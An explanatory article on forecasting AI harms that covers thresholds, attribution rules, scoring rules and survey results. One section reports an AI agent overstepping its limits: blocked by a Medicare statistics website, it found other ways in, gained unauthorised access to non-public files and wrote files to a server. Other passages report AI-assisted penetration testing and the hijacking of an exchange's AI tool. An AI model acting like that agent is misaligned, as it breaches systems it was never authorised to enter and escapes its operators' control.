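# Forecasting near-term harms from advanced AI, and how far pessimism about AI can be justified

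## What is forecast when someone forecasts harm from AI

Forecasting harm from artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how likely AI is to cause damage such as a cyberattack, an epidemic, mass unemployment or deaths, and by when. Governments, AI companies and researchers want these estimates to decide which dangers to prepare for first. A near-term forecast is one that people can check within about five years.

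Some of the most pessimistic writers on AI decline to make such forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, hold that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task) would kill everyone, but they do not say when it will come. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they count the date among the "hard calls" and treat the lethal danger as already known. Critics reply that the near future is normally easier to predict than the far future. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Sempere complains that some people hold views about AI that nobody can refute until humanity is already dying, and will not bet on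 the next few years.

The dispute is hard to follow without some definitions, because "AI will do terrible damage" can stand for several different claims.

### Forecasts, scenarios, warnings and concerns

A forecast names an event, a deadline and a probability. An example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), a question about critical infrastructure in the G20 countries, posted on a public forecasting site with a deadline of 1 July 2026. Written rules set in advance, called resolution criteria, counted a two-hour service outage as disruption but excluded espionage that disrupted nothing. Sixty-seven people made forecasts. When the question closed, their combined estimate was 4% and no such attack had happened. This single outcome is weak evidence about whether 4% was a good estimate, since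 an event with that probability fails to occur 24 times in 25.

A scenario describes a course of events and need not carry a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, uses two. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The institute asked its panel to assume one or the other and estimate how likely various harms would be. Sempere is wary of replacing forecasts with scenarios. A planner who works only from scenarios may be too confident that events will follow one of them, and may have no way of noticing that none fits.

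A warning calls for action. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes that call in its title and argues that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation. Readers may be right to act on a warning even if it gives no date. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have predicted that the first test would come six years later.

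A statement of concern expresses someone's attitude to a danger. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, the authorised probing of computer networks for weaknesses. One respondent said that colleagues had slowed full automation because it was too dangerous. The remark is useful evidence about practice, but no later event could settle whether it was right.

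### Capability, uplift and harm

People who forecast AI risk may be predicting what an AI system can do, how much it helps its users, or what damage results. For cyberattacks, these can differ widely.

A capability forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do, such as reach a given score on a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the models have to break into. In April 2026 it reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had disabled the models'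 safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could get from them.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. Anyone who extends such a curve is making a capability forecast, and the result depends on which rate they choose. Over a year, the length grows almost sixfold at the faster rate and less than threefold at the slower one. AISI declines to treat its curve as a prediction, and two later models have exceeded it by a wide margin.

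Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, and measuring it requires an experiment with human participants. Yu and colleagues matched 40 testers in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly assigned one member of each pair to work with an AI coding agent and the other to work without a language model. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. Testers with AI made 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for those without, so the uplift was a factor of about 2.7. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI made findings in the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without.

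The researchers also ran the same AI system alone. It made 22 findings, more than the average assisted tester, but never got into the internal network. The number of findings it made alone would therefore have been a poor guide to the deeper break-ins that people achieved with its help. Not everyone needed that help, since the highest individual score came from a tester working without AI.

Forecasters can also predict uplift itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* concerns a randomised trial in which the organisation Active Site tested whether language models help novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. Active Site wanted predictions of the result while the trial was still running.

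A harm forecast concerns damage in the world, such as deaths, financial losses or lost jobs. To get from capability to harm, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each has four factors, which in the simplest case multiply:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

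As an invented example, suppose that 100 groups each attack ten times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the chance of success, the expected damage rises to $40 million, and if AI also draws in another 100 groups, it rises to $80 million. But if defenders use AI to cut the chance of success to 1%, the expected damage from those 200 groups falls back to the original $20 million. A forecaster could know exactly what the AI can do and still not know which of these totals to expect.

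Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how the factors in one model would change as AI scored higher on two standard tests, and used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates at scale. For seven of the nine kinds of attack, the estimated risk was higher with 2025 AI than without AI. Murray and colleagues call capability assessments an imperfect proxy for risk and advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The estimates of uplift also varied more as the test tasks got harder, which is a serious weakness because the harder tasks are the ones relevant to future systems.

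### Degrees of belief, base rates and conditional forecasts

Forecasters treat a figure like RAND's 4% as a degree of belief. It cannot be a frequency, because the first half of 2026 happened only once. Someone whose degree of belief is 4% should pay up to $4, but no more, for a ticket that pays $100 if the attack happens.

Bayesian probability theory sets out how to revise degrees of belief as evidence comes in. Sempere accepts it as a model of a perfect reasoner, who has unlimited computing power and memory and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. He suspects that with AI the true hypothesis is often missing from the list. His example is that observers, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, failed to foresee the rise of large language models.

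Most forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. In a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, 67% of the yes/no questions resolved No. A forecaster who knew nothing else about one of those questions could have started at 33% for Yes and adjusted from there. Choosing the kind of event is difficult. In Sempere's example, a person thinking of founding a company could look up the success rate of start-ups, of all new businesses or of companies founded by friends, and would get different answers. Many of the harms people fear from AI have no obvious class of past events to consult.

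A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert answered 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures, thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, and regards slow progress as the only alternative would have an overall probability of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

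The institute also collected conditional forecasts of cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. If losses kept growing at their 2022–2025 rate, they would reach about $86 billion by then, so even the rapid-progress forecast implies slower growth.

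The difference between two conditional forecasts doesn't necessarily measure the effect of the condition. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. If the economy then stays bad, the party's victory predicts the bad economy without causing it. Similarly, worlds with rapid AI progress may differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, such as regulation, and those differences may account for part of the extra risk.

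Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is conditional. They expect that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but they leave open when someone will build it.

### Who makes the forecasts

Domain experts forecast within their own field, as the cybersecurity specialists did for Murray and colleagues. Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, usually on political and economic questions. Online communities such as Metaculus pool their members' estimates. People bet on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where the price serves as a probability. Company leaders forecast in interviews and essays. They know about systems the public has not seen, but they have a commercial interest in what others believe about AI.

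Forecasts of harm from AI can vary a good deal depending on who makes them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. Skilled forecasters also differ among themselves. Sempere notes that his group expected more far-reaching change from AI than the forecasters the institute had picked for an earlier study.

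AI systems now make forecasts too, typically using one or more language models with added research steps. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final probability. A system's hit rate means little without a comparison. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise would impress nobody.

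In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in performance between several AI systems and superforecasters. In a reply titled *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected to the use of human forecasts from 2024. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, though they do better in teams. It also suggested that the AI systems might have copied market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

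Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids the first two objections. Ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems, or bots. In the spring round, the latest for which Metaculus has described the procedure in full, the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots could not see them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the professionals' team scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

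On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 points means that if the professionals gave the true outcome 50%, the bots gave it roughly 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20.03 points, equivalent to 50% against 41%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

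De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He changed his mind in August 2026, when AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both. (He works with a company that enters it.)

Most questions in these contests settle within months. One in the spring round asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Forecasters who are equally good at such questions may not be equally good at predicting rare disasters or the state of the world in 2050. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that the best human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating how fast AI is progressing.

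### Pessimism about harm and scepticism about capability

A person can doubt that AI systems will be able to do very much (scepticism about capability) without expecting them to do great damage (pessimism about harm), and vice versa.

The institute's median expert, told to suppose that AI will rival the best humans by 2030, put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. That is alarming by ordinary standards, but much less pessimistic than the position of Yudkowsky and Soares, although they assume superintelligence, which is a stronger assumption than the institute's rapid scenario. Much of the disagreement is about what people would do before a catastrophe. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity.

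Someone with a low opinion of AI systems' abilities may expect harm for that reason. When asked how a major harm event might happen, the panel most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Such errors can happen only if people rely on AI, and they are more likely if the AI is less competent than its users believe.

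## Turning a feared harm into a question that can be settled

*Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), a question proposed in June 2025 for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's public site, had a ten-year limit and no description except a link to a news article. If a laboratory-made virus killed three million people in 2031, and one of its makers had asked a chatbot for help with a single step, forecasters who answered Yes and those who answered No could both claim to have been right.

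To prevent this, the writer of a question has to choose a threshold (how much damage counts), an attribution rule (what part AI must have played), a source whose account is final, and a deadline. Any of these choices can change the answer from Yes to No.

### Thresholds and attribution rules

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It defined a major harm event as one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A prediction-market question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, uses a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. It defines these as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible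 harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

One death counts as much as $2 billion in losses under the panel's threshold, $10 million under the market's and $100,000 under MIT's. A train crash that killed 60 people would meet the panel's threshold but not the market's or MIT's, while a cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet only the market's. Accidents kill 50 people far more often than they cost $100 billion, so if the panel's event happens, it will probably meet the threshold through deaths rather than financial losses.

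Attribution rules differ at least as much. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a broad rule in its monitor of AI incidents. Its *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) lists thefts of more than $600 million because the thieves used AI to deceive people and to scan software for weaknesses. The prediction-market rule is much narrower. An AI-led cyberattack counts only if it would have been impossible without AI. A strike by AI-led military hardware counts if its operators did not intend it and it would not have happened under manual control. Fake images and AI-written libel do not count if a person used AI as a tool.

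Question writers can draw on research into past incidents. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses more than 200 real cases to describe how AI causes harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drafted eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents to escalate and tested them on ten real and constructed cases. They found that such criteria depend on their underlying definitions, and they argue that common patterns in how criteria are designed cause some incidents to go systematically undetected.

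### Sources and deadlines

In 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* lists the breach as Incident 1707 and dates it 18 June, as did the prime minister. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), gives 18 July. If forecasters had been asked whether such a breach would happen by 30 June, the answer would have depended on which source was used to settle the question.

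The database is also limited because it relies on people to submit reports, so a question that used it as the only source would resolve No for any harm that nobody submitted. MIT publishes severity ratings for the incidents in the database, but a language model produces them, so the resolution of a question about severe incidents would depend on how the model rated them.

The question's writer must also decide whether the harm has to happen by the deadline or become known by it. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only in August, according to a company statement reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). It told the Australian government on 10 September, and the public heard on 24 September. Anyone who settled a question about AI break-ins on 1 July would have answered No in good faith, and the public would have had no reason to doubt that answer for almost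 three months. Waiting longer to settle a question catches more of these late discoveries, but forecasters then learn more slowly from their mistakes.

### The panel's forecasts of harm

The ninth wave of the panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is one of the fullest sets of harm forecasts so far. On its main question, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

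The institute also asked when the event would come, supposing that it does. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and a one-in-two chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying gives the experts' implied chances for the earlier dates:

chance by 2031 = 0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%

chance by 2035 = 0.62 × 0.50 = 31%

The same sums give 17.5% and 35% for superforecasters. The 2031 figure is the most useful for testing the panel because people will be able to check it within about five years.

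These results are only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of the event at 20%, 62% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2031, if it comes at all, at 60%, 10% and 25%. The medians are 62% and 25%, as in the real survey, and their product is 15.5%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives chances of 12%, 6.2% and 22.5% that the event comes by 2031, with a median of 12%. If the 20% expert and the 62% expert swapped their answers about timing, the medians for the two questions would stay the same, but the median of the multiplied chances would rise to 22.5%. A better method is to multiply each person's answers first and then take the median.

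The panel thought that such an event would most probably come from cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, then from autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, and then from transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The forecast for military systems depends heavily on the attribution rule. An air strike that AI helped to plan could easily kill 50 people as its commanders intended. A forecaster who counts that as an AI-driven event should give a much higher probability than one who counts only strikes that went wrong because of AI.

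The institute asked for separate forecasts of two other harms under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. One is a catastrophe in which AI directly kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the other is financial loss from cybercrime.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
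| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute's headline claim is that rapid progress makes an AI catastrophe about five times as likely. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 rapid progress makes it more than twelve times as likely.

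With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Some of the disagreement about this share was about attribution, since two people could expect the same pandemics and wars and still attribute different shares of the risk to AI. Panel members who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main dangers that don't involve AI to be substantial.

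### Reported losses as a proxy

The losses that victims report to the FBI are a proxy, meaning something easy to measure that stands in for the harm of interest. The risk levels that AI companies assign to their own models are another. The FBI's figure is useful for a forecasting question because it comes out every year, it existed before anyone worried about AI agents, and nobody has to decide which crimes AI caused.

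But the figure includes fraud that didn't involve AI, and it leaves out losses that victims never report. If victims reported 20% of their losses one year and 30% the next, the reported total would rise by half with no increase in crime. The figure also leaves out non-financial harms, such as a hospital's cancelled operations.

A single large event can also overwhelm the comparison. In October 2026 hackers stole more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The median expert's forecasts for 2026 under slow and rapid progress differ by $6 billion, so whether the FBI includes this theft in its total could matter more than the difference between the scenarios.

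The panel's question about democracy also used a published measure, the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The index classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that the number will reach four or more, and a 5% chance of five or more. The index could be used to settle how many are authoritarian, but not whether AI was responsible.

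### What a comparison of scenarios can show

The forecast of losses for 2031 is 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Rapid progress may itself cause the extra losses, and the panel's written reasons give some support for this. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Many respondents also expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to increase losses.

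The forecasts for 2026 are a reason for caution because they differ by 24%, although the year was almost half over when the experts answered and most of the progress that distinguishes the scenarios would come later. Later progress cannot cause thefts in 2026, so much of this gap probably has another explanation, for example that experts treated rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already more useful to criminals than they had thought. If so, some of the gap for 2031 has the same explanation.

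The comparison shows how strongly the experts' expectations of harm depend on AI progress, which is useful to a government deciding what to watch. The institute says only that the scenarios help it to "partially identify" the extra risk. Even that will be hard to check, because at most one of the two scenarios will come true and nobody will observe the losses in the other. If progress is moderate, neither set of forecasts will be settled.

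### A restriction that did not count

The institute also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the directive did not count, because the question was about restrictions on a release and Anthropic had already released both models. Many people would still call it a major government restricting an AI model. If the criterion had been "restricts access to an AI system", the question might have resolved Yes almost at once, although people could still have argued about whether an export control rests on safety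 grounds.

The ruling follows the written criterion. It also fits the argument of panelists who expected a long wait, who said that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology and seldom intervene before publication. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model, and to powers under the EU AI Act that were due to take effect in August. They may have been right that governments were ready to act, but under the criterion that did not make their forecasts correct. The 25% for 2028 therefore does not measure whether governments will intervene at all.

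### A share of panelists reported as a probability

In one of the panel's first surveys, in 2025, the institute described three scenarios: slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute then reported as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress. This is like concluding that a candidate who is expected to get 23% of the votes has a 23% chance of winning.

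The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions that the report had confused: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" as its most common answer, and what share of the panel will choose it. In titotal's example, someone thinks that rapid progress is 23% likely. They expect the panel to choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress is rapid, and 20% if it is not. Their probability that the panel will choose "rapid" should be

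0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The institute had asked about shares of panelists, and a similar calculation works for those. Suppose that this person expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it is not. The expected share is again 36%, which is also the best answer under the institute's squared-error scoring.

The error can be larger in the other direction. Someone with these views about the panel who answers 23% must think rapid progress is only about 4% likely, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is about 23%. The experts may not have believed this, because many of them may have misread the question, which was three and a half pages long. One superforecaster said he had misread it.

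The institute corrected its wording but defended the design. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a panel vote gives it something to score. It also argued that asking people to predict their peers' answers separates a stubborn person's own opinion from their view of what the group will conclude. These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but they do not make the vote a probability of rapid progress. titotal recommends asking for that probability directly and adding scorable questions about the vote.

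The institute pointed out that this was one question among 18 and that its main findings did not depend on it. But the probability of rapid progress affects any estimate of overall risk that combines the panel's later forecasts for slow and rapid progress. If slow progress is the only alternative, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 3.8% when rapid progress is given a 23% chance and 2.3% when it is given a 4% chance.

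### The Medicare breach and the Binance theft

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the Medicare breach in *Press conference* (2026). On 18 June, OpenAI's research team had an internal model research public spending on medicines. When the website repeatedly blocked it, the model tried other ways to get the information, gained unauthorised access to non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

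Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the files contained aggregated statistics and no individual medical data (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). The government closed the website and moved its data to more secure systems.

The Binance hack did enormous damage, but AI's part in it is harder to judge. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the hackers began in June by using a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers. On 20 October they hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, which helped them get into two more engineers' computers, and about nine days later they took the money. Ori Segal, the head of a security company, told the newspaper that the other steps were all familiar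 and that "none of it required a model".

Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. This evidence about the hackers' general habits makes it more likely that they also used AI of their own against Binance, but does not prove it.

Whether AI caused these harms depends on the rule:

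| Attribution rule | Medicare breach | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|
| AI played some part | Yes | Yes |
| It would not have happened without AI | Very probably | Unclear |
| It could not have happened without AI | Probably not | Probably not |
| AI went beyond what its user had asked | Yes | No sign of it |

The Medicare breach shows the difference between a harm that "would not" have happened without AI and one that "could not" have. A person researching medicine spending would very probably have given up or asked for the files, so without the agent there would have been no breach. But a human hacker could probably have broken in, since Marles compared the website's security to a fence that was not particularly high. The prediction-market question uses the "would not" test for military strikes and the "could not" test for cyberattacks, so an AI agent that breaks into a government system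 on its own initiative may not count.

The "would not" test is hard to apply to the Binance theft because outsiders cannot easily find out whether the hackers had another way to reach those engineers' computers. The rule about going beyond the user's request gives a clearer answer, because the hackers took over a tool and used it for their own purposes. The theft therefore should not count in a question about AI that escapes its users' control, but it should count in one about the dangers of companies installing AI tools.

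The damage would then have to pass the threshold, which is $100 billion for the panel and $1 billion for the market. The Medicare breach is far too small to meet either under any attribution rule. The Binance theft is about a sixteenth of the panel's threshold but six times the market's, so whether it counted for the market would depend on the attribution rule.

Even the size of the loss depends on the question's wording. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports Binance's statement that 98% of the affected token assets were back in place by 31 October. If that means 98% by value, the loss would be about $127 million, well below the market's threshold, if the question counted only what was still missing. If it asked about the amount stolen, the figure would be $6.34 billion, because the thieves still had the original money.

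## Scoring forecasts of rare harms

A scoring rule scores each forecaster's probability against the outcome of a question, and people can average these scores over many questions. According to Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Forecasts of rare harms need far more questions, because in nearly all of them the harm doesn't occur.

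### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. The same forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry.

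Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters can get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. Glenn Brier proposed his in 1950 for weather forecasts. He wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but states p. The expected Brier score is

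q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and (p − q)² is zero only if p equals q. Someone who believes a harm has a 10% chance therefore expects to score 0.09 for forecasting 10%, but 0.10 for forecasting 0% or 20%. The expected logarithmic score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also lowest only at p = q.

A simpler rule, which scores a forecast by the distance between the probability and the outcome, does not have this property. Lower scores are better, and someone who thinks a harm is 10% likely expects to score 0.18 by saying 10% but 0.10 by saying 0%. Under this rule, anyone who thinks a harm is less than 50% likely gets the best expected score by forecasting 0%.

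Improper rules can be hard to spot. Seismologists have ranked earthquake forecasts with a gambling score, in which forecasters gain by giving the actual outcome a higher probability than the group's average. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. If most of the group puts the chance of an earthquake too high, a forecaster can expect to score higher by understating the true chance than by reporting it.

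Proper scoring rules all favour the true probability, but they can rank two mistaken forecasters differently, however many questions there are. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that people have to choose a rule that suits their purpose. The Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities. If the true chance of a harm is 0.1%, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than a forecast of 0.3%, although the second would be more useful to an emergency planner. The logarithmic score depends on the ratio between probabilities, and it gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who said 0% if the event happens. Serafini and colleagues suggest that it may be the better choice where overconfidence could put lives at risk, as it could with catastrophic harm from AI. However, one event can outweigh the rest of a forecaster's record under this rule.

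### Calibration and Carlini's readers

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 should happen.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, 33% of the yes/no questions resolved Yes, so someone who answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. Useful forecasters also give high probabilities to some events and low ones to others, which proper scores reward.

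Calibration on rare events is hard to check. If 50 unrelated harms each have a 2% chance of happening, there is a 36% chance that none will (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A forecaster who gave each harm 2% could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still see none of them happen.

Overconfidence is sometimes visible before any question resolves. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked readers to make 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030. For quantities, he wanted a 90% interval, a range that the reader is 90% sure will contain the answer. One quantity was the share of other entrants that the best available AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

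When Carlini (2025) published the replies to that question, he pointed out that at most half of his readers could be right, because their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. If the readers had been well calibrated, about 90% of their ranges would normally contain the answer, and any reader could have guaranteed success by answering "0 to 100".

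One question does not prove much, since even a well-calibrated person misses one in ten of their 90% intervals, and many people may miss the same one. But Carlini found overconfidence on all of his questions, both among readers who expected AI to put everyone out of work and those who expected it to be useless. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

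He also asked about deaths and damage from AI. Readers who allowed for a million deaths or a trillion dollars of damage seem to have allowed for none as well, so they were at least not certain of disaster. But intervals are a poor way to ask about rare harms. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of any deaths and someone who thinks there is a 4% chance should both give a 90% interval of zero to zero, even though the second person thinks deaths are twice as likely.

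### Comparing forecasters with simple rules

Suppose that 100 questions each ask whether a different harm will happen this year, and two of the harms happen. Four forecasters would get these scores:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% on every question | 0.0200 |
| 2% on every question | 0.0196 |
| 5% on every question | 0.0205 |
| 50% on four questions, including both harms that happen, and 0% on the rest | 0.0100 |

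All four forecasters score far better than the 0.25 that a person gets by always answering 50%, but only the fourth has shown any skill at telling which harms are more likely. The first knows nothing, and the third scores worse than the first despite being right that harms sometimes happen.

A score therefore means little until it is compared with that of a simple rule, usually that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in a tournament that began in 2022 failed to beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

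The same comparison works for quantities. For the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026, the no-change forecast is the 2025 figure of about $21 billion, and extending the trend since 2022 gives about $26.5 billion. The institute's median expert predicted $25 billion or $31 billion, depending on how fast AI progresses. The experts will have improved on the trend only if the actual figure is closer to their forecast for the rate of progress that occurs than to $26.5 billion.

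When disasters are rare, the no-change rule takes a long time to fail. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, or one every 50 years on average. Until one happens, people who correctly say 2% have a worse record than people who say nearly 0%. Even after one catastrophe in 50 years, forecasting 2% gives an average Brier score of 0.0196, only slightly better than the 0.0200 for forecasting 0%.

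### A forecast of 2% against a forecast of 10%

Suppose one forecaster gives a harm a 2% chance each year and another gives it 10%. The difference matters a lot to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. After five years, the harm has not happened.

The first forecaster gave this outcome a probability of 0.98⁵, or about 90%. The second gave it 0.90⁵, or about 59%, so even the second forecaster thought that five quiet years were more likely than not. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

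(0.98 / 0.90)⁵ ≈ 1.5

Someone who initially thought the two forecasters were equally likely to be right should now give the first a 60% chance of being right. It would take about 27 years without the harm to favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1, since (0.98 / 0.90)²⁷ is about 10.

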